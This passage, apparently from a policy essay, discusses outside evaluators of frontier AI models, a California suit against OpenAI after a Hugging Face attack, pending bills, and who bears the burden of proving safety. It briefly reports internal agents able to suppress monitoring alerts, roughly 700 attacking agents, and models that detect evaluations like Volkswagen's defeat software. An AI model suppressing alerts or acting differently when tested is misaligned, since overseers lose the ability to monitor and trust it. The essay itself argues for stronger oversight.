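OpenAI replies that every major AI company has the same problem, and says it has published detailed technical and independent reports since the attack. Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026) notes that Bonta cites OpenAI's own disclosures, including one that its internal agents could suppress monitoring alerts. His figure of about 700 attacking agents matches the outside investigators' count, but it is unclear how heavily the state relies on their work. No court has ruled on the allegations.

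The money at stake depends on what counts as a violation. The state is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants. If a court counted 80 incidents, the penalty would be 80 × 2 × $2,500, or $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. If it instead counted a million misled customers, the penalty would be $5 billion. The court orders the state is seeking could matter more than either sum, because they would force OpenAI to stop the practices the court found unlawful.

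Litigation comes after the harm, and it can discourage outside testing. A developer that commissions an honest report and releases the model anyway has created evidence against itself. Its lawyers may therefore prefer evaluators to ask narrower questions or to give their worst news by phone. Courts could reduce this problem by treating a refusal to test as evidence of carelessness, which would make not testing as risky as getting a bad report. In the meantime, an evaluator should date its warnings, send them to a named executive and keep proof of delivery, because a warning is of little use in court if nobody can show that the company received it.

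### Preparing for a later law

An evaluator's work can also make a future law practical. Under the July version of the FRONTIER Act, the government would have had 180 days to write the rules for licensing IVOs. If Congress passed a similar law in July 2027, the rules would be due in January 2028. A founder who started in December 2026 and took as long as METR did to become able to assess whole companies would be ready in May 2029, 16 months after the rules were due. A founder who waited for the law to pass would be ready in December 2029.

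Lawmakers already base bills on the review capacity they can see. Representative Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the American AI Security Act, argues that outside organisations can help developers but lack the staff and security clearances to replace government reviews. His bill assigns the reviews to the NSA, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act instead chose private independent verification organisations (IVOs), a model that Fathom had promoted since 2025, and Fathom helped draft the bill.

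Evaluators should record how long each assessment took, what it cost, and which requests for access the developer refused. These records would help lawmakers set realistic deadlines and decide which powers an examiner needs. The details are easy to collect during voluntary work but almost impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

### Who has to prove what

Some campaigners for a ban on superintelligent AI think that outside evaluation does more harm than good. Many of the field's leading experts have warned that AI could cause human extinction, and they disagree about almost everything else, including how to make advanced systems safe. The critics argue that a company should therefore have to prove that its research won't kill everyone before it continues. Under outside evaluation, the company instead continues by default, and a small nonprofit has to prove that a particular model is dangerous.

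Evaluators admit that their tests can't establish that a system is safe, which is what the public thinks the tests do. Yet companies advertise that outsiders tested their models, and officials may take an evaluator's silence as a sign that nothing is urgently wrong. Evaluators also have a reason to stay polite, because they need access. Critics say developers get free testing and public credibility and give up almost nothing in return, while people and money that could have gone into campaigning for a law go into tests that no one has to act on.

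Much of this is correct. No outside evaluator can block a frontier model, and the cases of Claude Opus 4 and ChatGPT Agent depended on each developer's goodwill. The Hugging Face attack probably did more than any evaluation to interest American politicians in AI safety.

The usual reply is that a law is easier to pass and enforce when competent examiners already exist, because lawmakers can require companies to use them and need not create an inspectorate. The history of thalidomide supports both this reply and the critics. In 1960 a company applied to sell the drug in the United States. Frances Kelsey, an examiner at the Food and Drug Administration, thought the evidence of safety was inadequate and kept asking for more. She was still withholding approval in late 1961, when doctors in Europe linked the drug to severe birth defects. The country was lucky to have a competent examiner in place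 before the disaster. But Kelsey could hold the drug back only because a 1938 law required the company to submit evidence of safety. An outside expert without that legal power could only have published a warning.

Good examiners and a burden of proof on the company are therefore both necessary, and having one doesn't guarantee the other. The present bills divide the burden differently. The FRONTIER Act would make the largest developers show an IVO that their precautions are adequate, but the Secretary of Commerce would have to justify any order to suspend a model. Gottheimer's bill would generally make release depend on following the NSA's recommendations. If the NSA missed its deadline, though, the developer could go ahead, so a shortage of examiners could allow models to be released before their review was finished.

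Evaluators can shift some of the burden of proof to developers without waiting for Congress, by reviewing a developer's own case that a model is safe. METR did this with Anthropic's claims about Claude Opus 4.6 and automated research, and could criticise the evidence without having to prove that the model was dangerous. Such a report leaves the developer to resolve any unanswered questions, and is much harder for the developer to advertise than a list of tests that found nothing.

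The complaint that testing takes people away from campaigning is harder to settle, since nobody knows what those people would otherwise have achieved, and a biologist who writes good tests may not be a good lobbyist. But evaluators could avoid some of the harm with almost no extra work by stating on the first page of each report that the tests can't show the model is safe, and by refusing to let developers quote the results without that statement.

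Andrew Freedman of Fathom fears that evaluators without government oversight will drift towards approving their customers, but he told CNBC that working with such evaluators voluntarily is "a muscle worth developing in the interim". The two views are compatible if the interim is short. Each year without government backing gives lenient evaluators more time to win business from strict ones, and those that survived would be the obvious candidates for any later licences.

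Fathom has promoted licensing as the remedy, so it has an interest in the argument, although it takes no money from corporations. Licensing would help, but under the FRONTIER Act each developer would still hire its own IVO. The bill's main protection against lenient IVOs is an annual GAO report on whether they are independent of the industry. The bill would be stronger if it let the government assign IVOs to developers.

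### When a developer refuses to cooperate

A developer that wants no outside scrutiny can close some of these routes completely.

| Route | What the developer can withhold | What evaluators can still use |
|---|---|---|
| Release decision | Access before release, and any response | Almost nothing |
| Public reports | Unreleased models, records and interviews | Public products, former staff and the victims of incidents |
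| Customers | Extra access for assessments | Large buyers who are willing to go elsewhere |
| Insurers and investors | Private information about risk | Insurers that refuse cover, if the developer needs it |
| Courts | Voluntary disclosure | Subpoenas, sworn testimony and court orders |
| A later law | Help with drafting and trial audits | Experience from developers that do cooperate |

Where no law requires anyone to act on findings, public reports and courts are still the best ways to make them count, and they work better together. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the clearest example. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure the exhaust of three diesel cars on ordinary roads. Two were Volkswagens, and they emitted many times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The engineers needed no permission from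 the company. The Volkswagens had passed the official laboratory test because their software could detect it, much as some AI models can now detect an evaluation.

Outsiders supplied the evidence cheaply, but Volkswagen blamed technical faults for more than a year. It admitted the truth in September 2015 only because American regulators, who had the legal power to block sales of its new models, had threatened not to approve them. The following year it agreed to a settlement worth up to $14.7 billion.

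An AI evaluator can do the outsiders' part of this even if the developer is unwilling, as long as the dangerous model is on sale. Public testing and customer pressure can't reach a model the developer uses only internally. Before an incident, outsiders would probably learn about such a model only if an employee spoke up. After an incident, the victims may have their own evidence. Hugging Face, for example, published its finding that the intruders had accessed five customer datasets.

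An evaluator should reserve part of its budget, perhaps a fifth, for tests that need nobody's permission, and run them on the systems of cooperative and uncooperative developers alike. If it tested only the companies that gave it access, the others would avoid bad publicity by refusing, and developers still deciding whether to cooperate would have a reason not to.
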